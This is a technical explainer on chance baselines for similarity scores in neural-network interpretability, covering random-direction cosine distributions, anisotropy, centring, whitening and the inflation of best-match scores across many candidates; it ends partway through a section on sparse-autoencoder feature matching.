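# Chance baselines for geometric similarity scores in high-dimensional neural networks

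## What similarity scores measure and what a chance baseline is

A geometric similarity score measures how closely two parts of a neural network line up. Researchers often cite a high score as evidence that the two parts are related. A chance baseline is the score, or range of scores, that the same measure gives when the claimed relation is absent. For example, cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at a right angle. A cosine similarity of 0.1 is 2.8 standard deviations from the average for random directions in a network whose internal state has 768 dimensions, and 6.4 standard deviations from it in a network with 4,096. But the same score is unremarkable as the best of a few hundred candidates in 768 dimensions, or of more than ten billion in 4,096, and searches of both sizes occur in practice.

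Most of these scores come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Nobody designs those mechanisms by hand, so researchers have to infer them, and geometry is one of the easier kinds of evidence to obtain.

### What people compare

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. They are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input.

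Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare this vector to a shared memory that each layer adds to rather than simply overwrites. The running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding a result back. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the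 stream at another, working in a small slice of the stream that is often 64 or 128 dimensions wide.

A vector has a length and a direction, and much interpretability work assumes that the direction carries the meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model in which every feature, such as "is written in French", has its own direction. The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present in the input. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such special role, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation also preserves the angles between directions, which is a good reason to measure angles. However, networks can represent more features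 than they have dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and two features with unrelated meanings can still have a cosine somewhat above or below zero.

Five kinds of comparison recur in the literature:

| Objects | Typical case | Common score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two directions | the same concept, extracted from two datasets | cosine similarity |
| A direction and a dictionary | one feature against all the features another method found | maximum cosine similarity |
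| Two subspaces | the slices of the stream that two heads write to | principal angles, projection kernel |
| Two weight matrices | what one head writes and what a later head reads | composition score |
| Two sets of activations | two models' responses to the same inputs | centered kernel alignment (CKA) |

Here, a dictionary is a large set of directions, usually from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions. A subspace is a flat slice through the origin, like a plane in ordinary space. Principal angles measure the tilt between two subspaces.

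These scores have different chance levels. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports two of them for a residual stream of roughly 4,000 dimensions. Pairs of random low-dimensional subspaces had a mean principal angle of about 88.7 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. For CKA, comparing activations projected onto a meaningful subspace with the same activations projected onto a random one gave a chance level of about 0.2. By contrast, a cosine of 0.2 between two directions in that space would be more than twelve standard deviations from chance.

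### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product of a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 2, 1) is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Their cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. For c = (2, −2, 1), the dot product with a is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so a and c are at right angles and their cosine is 0. Multiplying any of these vectors by ten doesn't change the cosines, because the dot product and the length both grow tenfold.

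The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. This share is 79% for a and b, and 1% for vectors with a cosine of 0.1.

### Null models, p-values and effect sizes

Whether a score of 0.89 is high depends on what scores would arise by chance. A null model is an explicit procedure for generating those chance scores. A simple one keeps a and replaces b with a direction drawn at random, with every direction equally likely.

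Repeating the draw many times gives a distribution of scores, called the null distribution. In three dimensions it is flat, meaning the cosine is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a score at least as high as the one observed. The interval from 8/9, the score for b, to 1 covers one eighteenth of the range, so the p-value is 1/18, or about 0.056. The spread of the null distribution shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension. In 768 dimensions the distribution is a narrow peak around zero, and the same cosine would lie almost 25 standard deviations above zero.

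*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives this peak and uses three standard deviations as its threshold for significance, because over 99.7% of random pairs fall within that distance. By that rule, a cosine of 0.1 is not significant in 768 dimensions but is well above the threshold in 4,096.

A chance baseline has to reproduce the way the researcher computed the score. For example, a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and they often compute it by averaging many activation differences between paired examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises how well the vector represents its data with the mean cosine between the vector and the individual differences. Suppose the differences are 100 unrelated random directions of length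 1 in a very large space. Their average has a length of about 0.1, and its dot product with each of them is about 0.01, so the cosine is about 0.1, only because each direction is part of the average. A null model of two independent random directions would give a cosine near 0, which would make the 0.1 look like a finding.

A p-value describes how badly the data fit one specified null model, and a bad fit may only mean that the null model was a poor one. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value is not the probability that chance alone produced the data.

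A p-value does not measure effect size, which is how far a score lies above chance on the measure's own scale. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 between a single pair of directions has a p-value below one in ten billion, yet the directions share only 1% of their squared length. Whether that 1% matters depends on the network, not on the p-value. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which calls a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline", reports both quantities. It rescales each score so that zero marks the upper edge of the chance range and 1 still marks perfect similarity, and it gives the p-value alongside.

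### Many comparisons

When there is no real effect, a test with a cutoff of p < 0.05 still gives a false positive one time in twenty on average. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* calculates that 100,000 such tests on brain scans would produce an average of 5,000 false positives. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

Interpretability can face the multiple-comparisons problem on a larger scale than brain imaging does. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible connection between components that write to the residual stream and components that read from it. That came to 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096. If the Pythia pairs were all random directions, roughly twenty of them would still have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. Wang corrects for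 the number of pairs.

The search is often less visible. Gröger and colleagues note that studies routinely compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which raises the expected score even when the models have nothing in common. Wasserstein and Lazar point out more generally that this problem arises even without formal tests, whenever researchers choose what to present based on the results and don't tell readers about the choice and its basis.

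The standard demonstration that uncorrected tests produce false positives is a brain scan of a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume) for a change in signal during the photographs. At an uncorrected cutoff of p < 0.001, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Sixteen did, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. The cluster is weaker evidence of a real response than it looks, because standard processing smooths the data and so spreads noise across neighbouring voxels. The team repeated the analysis with two corrections, one limiting the probability of any false positive at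 all (the family-wise error rate) and the other limiting the expected share of false positives among the findings (the false discovery rate). No voxel passed under either correction, even with the limits relaxed to 25%. Uncorrected tests were common at the time. In the full paper of 2010, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* for 2008 and found that 193 had corrected for multiple comparisons, so about a quarter had not.

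### Three questions that need three null models

Correcting for the size of a search does not help if the null model does not fit the question. "Is this score above chance?" can mean at least three things.

A chance baseline can test whether two directions, or two sets of activations, are related at all. For two directions, the null model draws random directions from an isotropic distribution, one that spreads equally in all directions. For two sets of activations, it shuffles how inputs are paired between the sets, so that any real correspondence disappears. Similarity scores often exceed this kind of baseline easily. The activations of trained language models are usually anisotropic, meaning that some directions carry much more variance than others, so two directions computed from them tend to be partly aligned whatever they represent.

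To test whether a relation between directions is stronger than the data's general shape would produce, the null model must have that same shape. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) draws random directions with the same covariance as the model's own activations, so that they spread widely or narrowly in the same places, and records the cosine that only 5% of random pairs exceed. This threshold was 0.26 on OLMo-3, 0.90 on Llama and 0.995 on Qwen. The directions for "ethics" and "moral" in Qwen had a cosine of 0.90, which is well within that model's chance range. The range extends so high because a few dimensions have enormous values, and nearly every random direction aligns with them. The recommended fix is to rescale each dimension by its own standard deviation before computing anything.

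How much the choice matters is clearest when one vector faces several null models. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, took a steering vector for the model Qwen3-14B, meant to reduce its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and compared its effect on behaviour with that of 320 random vectors from each of three recipes:

| Null model | Spread of cosine with the real vector | Random vectors with a larger effect |
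| --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic directions | 0.014 | 0 of 320 |
| Random directions within the eight main directions of the activations | 0.34 | 0 of 320 |
| The same paired examples, with the sign of each difference flipped at random | 0.58 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector passed against the isotropic directions and the eight main directions, but against the sign-flipped vectors it failed the strict 1% criterion that the team had fixed in advance. The four vectors that beat it all had cosines above 0.80 with it. The paired differences share a dominant axis, so flipping their signs at random often produces a near-copy of the vector being tested. Luo and colleagues do not think this makes the test invalid, but it does narrow what a failure means, and they recommend publishing the spread of cosines next to the p-value. That seems right, because a null model built from the same data can be too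 close to the original to tell apart from it, while an isotropic one can be too easy to beat.

Finally, "above chance" can mean that training produced the relation. Comparisons with random directions or shuffled pairs can't show this, because a relation may be real, and stronger than the data's overall shape would suggest, but still come from the architecture or the input. The natural null model is an untrained network of the same design, a control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for in general. This control may add little for scores computed from weights alone, since Wang finds that a randomly initialised model scores at the chance level that random rotations predict. It is more useful for activations, because when two untrained networks process the same sentences, both sets of activations reflect those sentences and can resemble each other before any training.

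## The cosine similarity of two random directions

The null distribution of the cosine between a fixed direction and one drawn uniformly at random has an exact formula. In high dimensions, it is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Vectors from real networks often violate the formula's assumptions, sometimes so badly that unrelated vectors commonly have a cosine of 0.9.

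### The exact distribution

Rotating two vectors together leaves their cosine unchanged, so we can rotate two random directions until the first points at the north pole of a sphere of radius 1. The second is then a random point on that sphere, and the cosine is its height above the equator. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses this picture to explain that two random directions in many dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal (at right angles) because nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator.

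The points at an angle θ from the pole form a ring of radius sin θ. On an ordinary sphere the ring is a circle, and its length is proportional to sin θ. In d dimensions the ring itself has d − 2 dimensions, so its size is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). Scaling this so that the total probability is 1 gives the density of the angle, as stated by Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*:

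h(θ) = C · (sin θ)^(d−2), with C = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The density at 80 degrees is 98% of its peak at 90 degrees in three dimensions, but less than a hundred-thousandth of it in 768 dimensions.

For the cosine x = cos θ, the same density becomes

f(x) = C · (1 − x²)^((d−3)/2)

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, which is why the null distribution in the earlier three-dimensional example was flat.

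The mean and variance don't require the density. If u is the random point, the cosine is its first coordinate, u₁. The sphere is symmetric, so u₁ and −u₁ have the same distribution and the mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. Since the mean is 0, this is the variance.

Cai and colleagues show that the distribution, suitably rescaled, is already very close to normal in five dimensions. For most purposes one can therefore multiply a cosine by √d and read the result as a number of standard deviations. Far out in the tails the normal curve is slightly too generous, because a cosine can't exceed 1. A bound that holds in every dimension from two upward is

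P(|cos| ≥ t) ≤ (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) ≤ e^(−(d−1)t²/2)

The probability that two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of at least t in absolute value is at most (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2). To prove this, one substitutes 1 − x² = (1 − t²)(1 − y²) in the integral of the cosine's density from t to 1. This gives (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) times an integral no larger than that of the density from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues prove a similar bound with an unspecified constant in front. For a cosine of at least 0.1 in absolute value in 4,096 dimensions, the first bound is about one in 900 million, and the true probability is about one in 7 billion.

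The exact density gives these cut-offs, which count cosines of either sign:

| Dimensions | Example | Standard deviation | 95% of pairs lie within | One pair in a million lies beyond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | the slice used by one attention head | 0.088 | ±0.173 | ±0.415 |
| 768 | GPT-2 small | 0.036 | ±0.071 | ±0.175 |
| 2,304 | Gemma-2 2B | 0.021 | ±0.041 | ±0.102 |
| 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | ±0.031 | ±0.076 |

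The normal approximation gives 0.432 instead of 0.415 for the last figure for 128 dimensions, and it agrees with the other entries to within 0.002. All of these cut-offs are for one pair chosen in advance, not for the best of many pairs.

### When some directions carry more variance

Suppose that a and b are two independent draws from the same anisotropic distribution, with mean zero. Choose axes along the principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions in which the data vary, and call the variances along them λ₁ to λ_d. The dot product is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ. Each product has mean 0 and variance λᵢ², so the dot product has variance Σλᵢ². The squared length of each vector averages Σλᵢ. If the lengths don't vary much, dividing by them gives

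Var(cos) ≈ Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = 1 / d_eff

The effective dimension d_eff, also known as the participation ratio, equals d when every direction has the same variance and 1 when all the variance lies along a single line. *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (Smith, Ortmann and colleagues, 2023) derives this approximation for comparing the effects of drugs on cells. In the paper's simulations with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, the predicted and observed variances had a correlation of 0.9995.

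The formula has a weakness that shows up in an extreme case, where one of 768 orthogonal directions holds half the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. The squared fractions of the total variance add up to 0.5² + 767 × (0.5/767)² = 0.2503, so the effective dimension is 1/0.2503, or just under 4. The formula then gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 0.036 for isotropic data.

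For normally distributed data, a standard deviation of 0.5 is too high because the approximation requires that no single direction contribute much of the variance, and here one contributes half. A vector with a large component along this direction is also unusually long, and dividing by its length limits the component's effect on the cosine. Averaging over the actual lengths gives a standard deviation of about 0.35. The figure of 0.5 would be right if every vector had exactly half its squared length along the main direction, and the cosines would then cluster around +0.5 and −0.5. With either standard deviation, a cosine of 0.1 is well within the range expected by chance, although it is 2.8 standard deviations from zero in the isotropic case.

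Trained networks can have effective dimensions this low. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several 12-layer models with 768-dimensional residual streams and measured the participation ratio at each layer. It fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last layer. By the formula, the cosine between two unrelated centred activations would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the middle layers and 0.12 or less at the last layer.

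Some papers use "effective dimensionality" for a different quantity. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) uses it for the number of principal components needed to retain 98% of the variance. In the worked example that number is 738, because the 767 small directions together hold half the variance and almost all of them are needed to reach 98%. The participation ratio, which is 4, determines the spread of the cosine instead.

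Anisotropy widens the null distribution only when both vectors come from anisotropic distributions. If a and b come from distributions with covariance matrices Σ_a and Σ_b, the variance of their cosine is about tr(Σ_aΣ_b) / (tr Σ_a · tr Σ_b), where tr denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This equals 1/d if either distribution is isotropic. For example, Luo and colleagues compared isotropic random vectors with a real steering vector in Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014, or 1/√5,120. Any steering vector in that model would have given the same number, so comparing real vectors with isotropic random ones can't show how anisotropic the real ones are.

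### When the vectors share a mean

The effective dimension describes the spread of the data around their mean. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes this explicit: on centred data, the participation ratio measures the shape of the spread and not the shared mean direction. A shared mean does something different to the null distribution, because it moves the centre away from zero. For independent vectors with mean μ, Smith and colleagues give the approximation

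E[cos] ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + Σλᵢ)

This is the share of the average squared length that comes from the mean.

Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the resulting vectors have no negative entries. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, each output has a mean of 1/√(2π), and its square has a mean of 1/2. The expected cosine between two such vectors is about (1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π, or 0.32. In 768 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.03, so nearly every unrelated pair scores close to 0.32. Under the isotropic null model, a score of 0.32 would be almost nine standard deviations above zero.

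The average cosine of two random vectors depends on the distribution of their entries. Tessari, Yao and Hogan (2024), in *Surpassing Cosine Similarity for Multidimensional Comparisons*, simulated vectors with entries spread evenly between 0 and 1 and found cosines of about 0.75. This matches the ratio of the squared mean (1/4) to the mean square (1/3), which is 3/4. When the entries had both signs, the average cosine went to zero.

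Vectors inside language models usually have a shared mean too. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath observed in 2018 that trained word embeddings (one vector per word) share a dominant mean direction and a few top principal components, which encode word frequency rather than meaning. In 2019 Ethayarajh extended the analysis to BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, where each vector also depends on the surrounding text, and found anisotropy across layers.

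Later measurements vary widely between models. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, computed the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in 13 small models. The average was positive in every model, including 0.02 for RoBERTa-base, 0.27 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for one version of BERT. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports averages for the last hidden states of different prompts of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but around 0.8 in a Pythia model. Holmström and colleagues compared random pairs of hidden states in 21 models, at the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, and found averages from 0.86 to 0.99. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer. No single correction could cover this range, so the baseline has to come from the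 same model, layer and kind of vector as the score.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the offset directly. It averaged the vectors for each distinct token, then divided the distance of these averages from their common centre by the centre's distance from the origin. In GPT-2 this ratio was around 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last layer. By the formula above, these ratios imply expected cosines of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 between the averages for two arbitrary tokens.

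Data with a high average cosine can still vary in many directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) discusses this objection to the common use of average cosine to measure isotropy, which properly refers to how evenly the variance is distributed. Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but capturing 98% of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT and only two in Qwen. Subtracting the mean would leave Qwen's vectors almost in a plane, while OPT's would still spread over thousands of directions, though possibly unevenly.

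### What centring and whitening repair and what they distort

Centring, or subtracting the mean vector before computing cosines, brings the expected cosine of unrelated vectors back to about zero. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested it while examining a claim that a certain type of sparse autoencoder learns nearly the same dictionary on every training run. The entries of such a dictionary start out as the centres of clusters of activations. In Pythia-160m, these cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.362 with each other before centring and 0.002 after. Without centring, two dictionaries can therefore look alike merely because their entries all point partly in the direction of the mean.

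Centring removes most of the anisotropy from some vectors, such as token embeddings. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites 2021 work by Biś and colleagues showing that they are nearly isotropic around their centre, and a 2025 analysis that attributes their common shift to Adam, a standard training algorithm. Centring adds little for a steering vector computed as the difference between two activations, because the subtraction has already cancelled their shared mean, though it leaves any other anisotropy in place.

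Centring a small set of vectors on its own mean biases their cosines downward, because the centred vectors must sum to zero. If n vectors have equal lengths after centring, their average cosine is exactly −1/(n−1). Five unrelated concept directions would have cosines of about −0.25, and two would have a cosine of −1. It is safer to compute the mean from a large independent sample.

Subtracting the mean can also remove information that is relevant to the comparison. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared the geometry of a language model's vectors for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the correlation across all pairs from 0.185 to 0.301. But the analysis depended on comparisons within each type of group, and centring lowered the correlation within all three types tested, for example from 0.455 to 0.375. The paper kept the uncentred vectors.

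After centring, whitening rescales the data along each principal component so that every direction has variance 1, which restores the cosine's isotropic standard deviation of 1/√d. This can reveal information that ordinary cosines miss. In Qwen3-8B and several other models, Holmström and colleagues found layers where two principal components held 98% of the variance. A classifier given only those two components identified the language of a text no better than chance, while one given only the remaining components was right 96 to 99% of the time. Cosines between unwhitened vectors in those layers mostly reflect the two components without the language information.

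Whitening amplifies low-variance directions, which also amplifies noise. Smith and colleagues find that equal variances minimise the spread of the cosine, which should make real matches easier to detect, but they caution that adding features of pure noise also shrinks the spread without improving detection. Whitening also changes angles, so two directions can be orthogonal after whitening yet strongly aligned in the space where the network's weights act on them. A whitened cosine therefore reflects the statistics of the data more than how a later layer will process the two directions.

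Whitening fails in a more basic way when there are too few samples. If a researcher whitens n vectors using their own covariance, and n is no more than d + 1, every pair generally has the same cosine of −1/(n−1). Five hundred activations from a 768-dimensional model would all have cosines of −1/499 with each other, whatever they originally represented. Whitening therefore needs a covariance estimated from many more samples than dimensions, or one smoothed toward the isotropic case.

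*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* recommends per-dimension rescaling, a version that takes less computation and ignores correlations between coordinates. Brzozowski and Chung object that it gives special treatment to axes that have no special meaning in the residual stream. The objection is sound in principle, but a few of Qwen's dimensions have enormous values, which would be unlikely if training treated all axes alike. Rescaling suits that case but won't help when the dominant direction is spread over many coordinates.

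Another option is to leave the vectors unchanged and measure their null distribution. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream. The contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, which suggests that each layer partly reverses the one before. The team counted any cosine of −0.1 or lower as a reversal, a cut-off 6.4 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null model. For a more realistic baseline, they paired one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. These mismatched pairs had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the isotropic value, which puts the cut-off about three standard deviations from the mean. If the null distribution is roughly normal, that changes the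 p-value from less than one in ten billion to about one in 600. The average cosine of −0.2 is still six standard deviations from the mismatched mean, so the main finding holds. Because each layer's input includes the previous layer's output, Patrawala and colleagues don't treat this dependence as proof of a correction mechanism, and they test for one separately by intervening on the model.

For activations, mismatched pairs are a better default baseline than the 1/√d rule because they keep the offset and anisotropy of the original vectors and require no formula or choice of preprocessing.

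### Orthogonality is what chance predicts

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a cosine near zero as evidence that a network represents two concepts separately. In 768 dimensions, 95% of isotropic random pairs lie within about 4 degrees of a right angle, and in 4,096 dimensions within about 1.8 degrees. An angle of 89 degrees between two concept directions is therefore at chance level. Oskin, whose results include many angles close to 90 degrees, warns that such angles are "easy to over-read" and compares them with matched null models.

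*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares linear probes, which are directions trained to read a particular property from a model's activations. In a space of about 8,000 dimensions, 99.9% of simulated pairs of random directions had cosines within ±0.036. The paper interprets probe cosines in this range as random alignment, not as a sign that the model has separated the properties. However, a real but slight overlap with a cosine of 0.02 would also fall inside this range.

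Orthogonality is informative when the null model predicts something else. If unrelated activations in a model have an average cosine of 0.9, a cosine of 0 between two of them is remarkable. A group of directions can also be closer to perpendicular than chance would explain, which matters in the dispute over whether language models represent concept hierarchies orthogonally. For isotropic random pairs in d dimensions, d · cos² averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The average across 200 independent pairs should fall between about 0.8 and 1.2 95% of the time. An average of 0.5 would be evidence that something makes the directions more orthogonal than random ones, even though no single pair would look unusual.

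## How searching many candidate directions raises the best score

Researchers often compare a direction with every direction in a dictionary and report the highest cosine, called the maximum cosine similarity (MCS). Among 24,576 random candidates in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine averages about 0.15, which is four standard deviations above the mean of zero for a single random pair.

### One direction against many candidates

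Let F(t) be the probability that a single random cosine is at most t. The best of M cosines is at most t only if all of them are, so for independent candidates

P(best ≤ t) = F(t)^M

The p-value of a best score t is therefore 1 − F(t)^M. When this is small, it is close to M times the p-value for a single pair. In 768 dimensions, a single random pair has a cosine of 0.2 or more about once in 90 million draws. If the best cosine among 24,576 candidates is 0.2, its p-value is about one in 3,700.

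A rule of thumb for the best score comes from asking which cosine, on average, just one candidate out of M would exceed by chance. The probability that a random cosine exceeds t falls roughly as e^(−dt²/2). Setting M · e^(−dt²/2) equal to 1 and solving for t gives

best cosine ≈ √(2 ln M / d)

The exact distribution allows a check on this rule:

| Dimensions | Candidates | Average best cosine | 95% of searches stay below | √(2 ln M / d) |
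| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 8,192 | 0.329 | 0.374 | 0.375 |
| 768 | 24,576 | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.082 |

The rule overestimates the average best score because the true tail is thinner than e^(−dt²/2). For searches of these sizes, the best score among unrelated candidates exceeds the rule's value only 5 to 8% of the time, so the rule works better as a significance threshold than as an estimate of the typical best score.

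*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a sharper law for the largest absolute cosine among M candidates in d dimensions: d · cos² is close to 2 ln M − ln ln M. For 24,576 candidates in 768 dimensions, the law predicts a best cosine of 0.153, and the exact average is 0.152. Counting both signs is like doubling the number of candidates, which has little effect because the best cosine depends on M only through its logarithm. Doubling the 8,192 candidates in 128 dimensions raises the average best cosine from 0.33 to 0.34. The number of dimensions matters much more, so a million candidates in 4,096 dimensions produce a lower best score than a few hundred in 768.

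### The closest pair in a set

Finding the two most similar features in a dictionary means comparing every pair. A set of n directions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly n²/2, so the rule of thumb gives a score of about √(4 ln n / d) for the closest pair. This is about √2 times the score of the best match for one chosen direction.

The step from n²/2 pairs to this formula needs a proof, because the pairs share directions. Any two of the cosines are independent, even if their pairs share a direction, but all of them together are not. For example, if a is very close to b and b to c, then a must be close to c. Cai and colleagues show that this dependence doesn't affect the result in the limit. As n and d grow, d · cos² − 4 ln n + ln ln n for the closest pair converges to a fixed distribution, as long as ln n grows no faster than √d.

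For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, the rule gives 0.23 and the more exact calculation gives about 0.21. A cosine of 0.2 between two features is therefore unremarkable if they were found by scanning the whole dictionary. The same cosine between one feature chosen in advance and its nearest neighbour would be strong evidence against chance.

In a low-dimensional space, the closest pair of directions can have a high cosine by chance alone. Cai and colleagues calculate that this cosine can reach 0.615 among 50 directions in 30 dimensions.

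### Subspaces and combinations of candidates

A search can also cover infinitely many candidates. The cosine between a direction and a subspace is the highest cosine between that direction and any vector in the subspace. Suppose the direction is a random unit vector in d dimensions, and the space is rotated so that the first k axes span the subspace. The squared cosine is then the sum of the vector's first k squared coordinates. Each averages 1/d, so the sum averages k/d and the cosine is about √(k/d). In GPT-2 small, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.29 with the 64-dimensional subspace that an attention head writes to, and about 0.71 with a subspace of half the dimensions.

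This formula also covers a combination of s features chosen in advance, since they span an s-dimensional subspace. Its value is too low if the researcher first searches a dictionary for the s features that fit best. Fan and colleagues prove that, with such a search over M independent candidates, d · cos² behaves like the sum of the s largest of M squared standard normal numbers. This is because d · cos² for each candidate is roughly the square of a standard normal number, and random candidates in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so their contributions add up.

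Suppose we approximate a direction in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2 2B with the best ten features from a dictionary of 16,384. If the features are random, the squared cosine with the direction, multiplied by 2,304, averages about 17 for the best feature and about 12 for the tenth best. The ten values add up to about 135, so the cosine between the approximation and the direction is √(135/2,304), or 0.24. Ten random features chosen in advance would reach only 0.07. A cosine of 0.24 from the best ten features is therefore no evidence that the dictionary is related to the direction.

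The inflation is largest when there are few dimensions and many candidates. Fan and colleagues demonstrate this with gene-expression data from 90 people. They tried to predict the activity of one gene, CHRNA6, from 47,292 probes that measure the activity of other genes. A correlation is the cosine between two lists of numbers after centring, so here the people are the dimensions and the probes are the candidates. The lasso, a standard selection method, picked 25 probes, and their best linear combination had a correlation of 0.92 with the activity of CHRNA6.

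To find the chance level, the team replaced the gene's activity with random numbers, searched the real probes for the best combination of 25, and repeated this more than a thousand times. The median correlation was 0.995, so the apparently excellent fit of 0.92 was worse than what a thorough search finds in noise. The fits with two and three probes exceeded the 90th percentile of chance, but none with four or more did.

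The simulation was necessary because the sum-of-squares law fails here. The 25 largest squares add up to about 350, and dividing by 90 would give a squared correlation of almost 4, when the maximum is 1. The law works only when the sum is small compared with d.

A fit can fail this test even when the selected variables are relevant, because the benchmark is the best combination that a search could find and the lasso usually finds a worse one. In simulations by Fan and colleagues in which four out of 400 variables mattered, the fit failed the test in 40 to 70% of runs with 100 observations and in 3 to 20% of runs with 160.

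### Candidates that resemble one another

Real dictionaries contain near-duplicates, so their features are not independent candidates, which lowers the best score that an isotropic random direction achieves. M times the single-pair p-value is still an upper limit on the p-value of the best match, however the candidates are arranged, so the correction remains valid but may be too strict. The difference is often small. If 8,192 candidates in 128 dimensions consisted of 4,096 identical pairs, the average best cosine would fall from 0.33 to 0.31. Fan and colleagues also found only a mild effect when half of 1,000 candidates had pairwise correlations of 0.8.

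When the target and the candidates are both anisotropic, the best score among many candidates can be much higher than the isotropic formula √(2 ln M / d) predicts. Replacing d with the effective dimension only roughly corrects for this, because the extreme scores depend on the few largest variances and not just on how concentrated the variance is overall.

The approach in the gene study avoids both problems because it keeps the real candidates, with all their similarities to one another, and replaces only the target. For a dictionary of features, one would draw unrelated targets with the same anisotropy as the real one, find the best match for each, and compare the real target's best score with theirs. Searches over pairs of layers need similar treatment, usually with permutation tests.

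### The two peaks of maximum cosine similarity

The extreme-value formula explains a pattern found in early experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers trained dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features on 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, they recorded its MCS with the features in a larger one. When they compared the 1,024-feature dictionary with the 8,192-feature one, the scores peaked near 1 and near 0.3.

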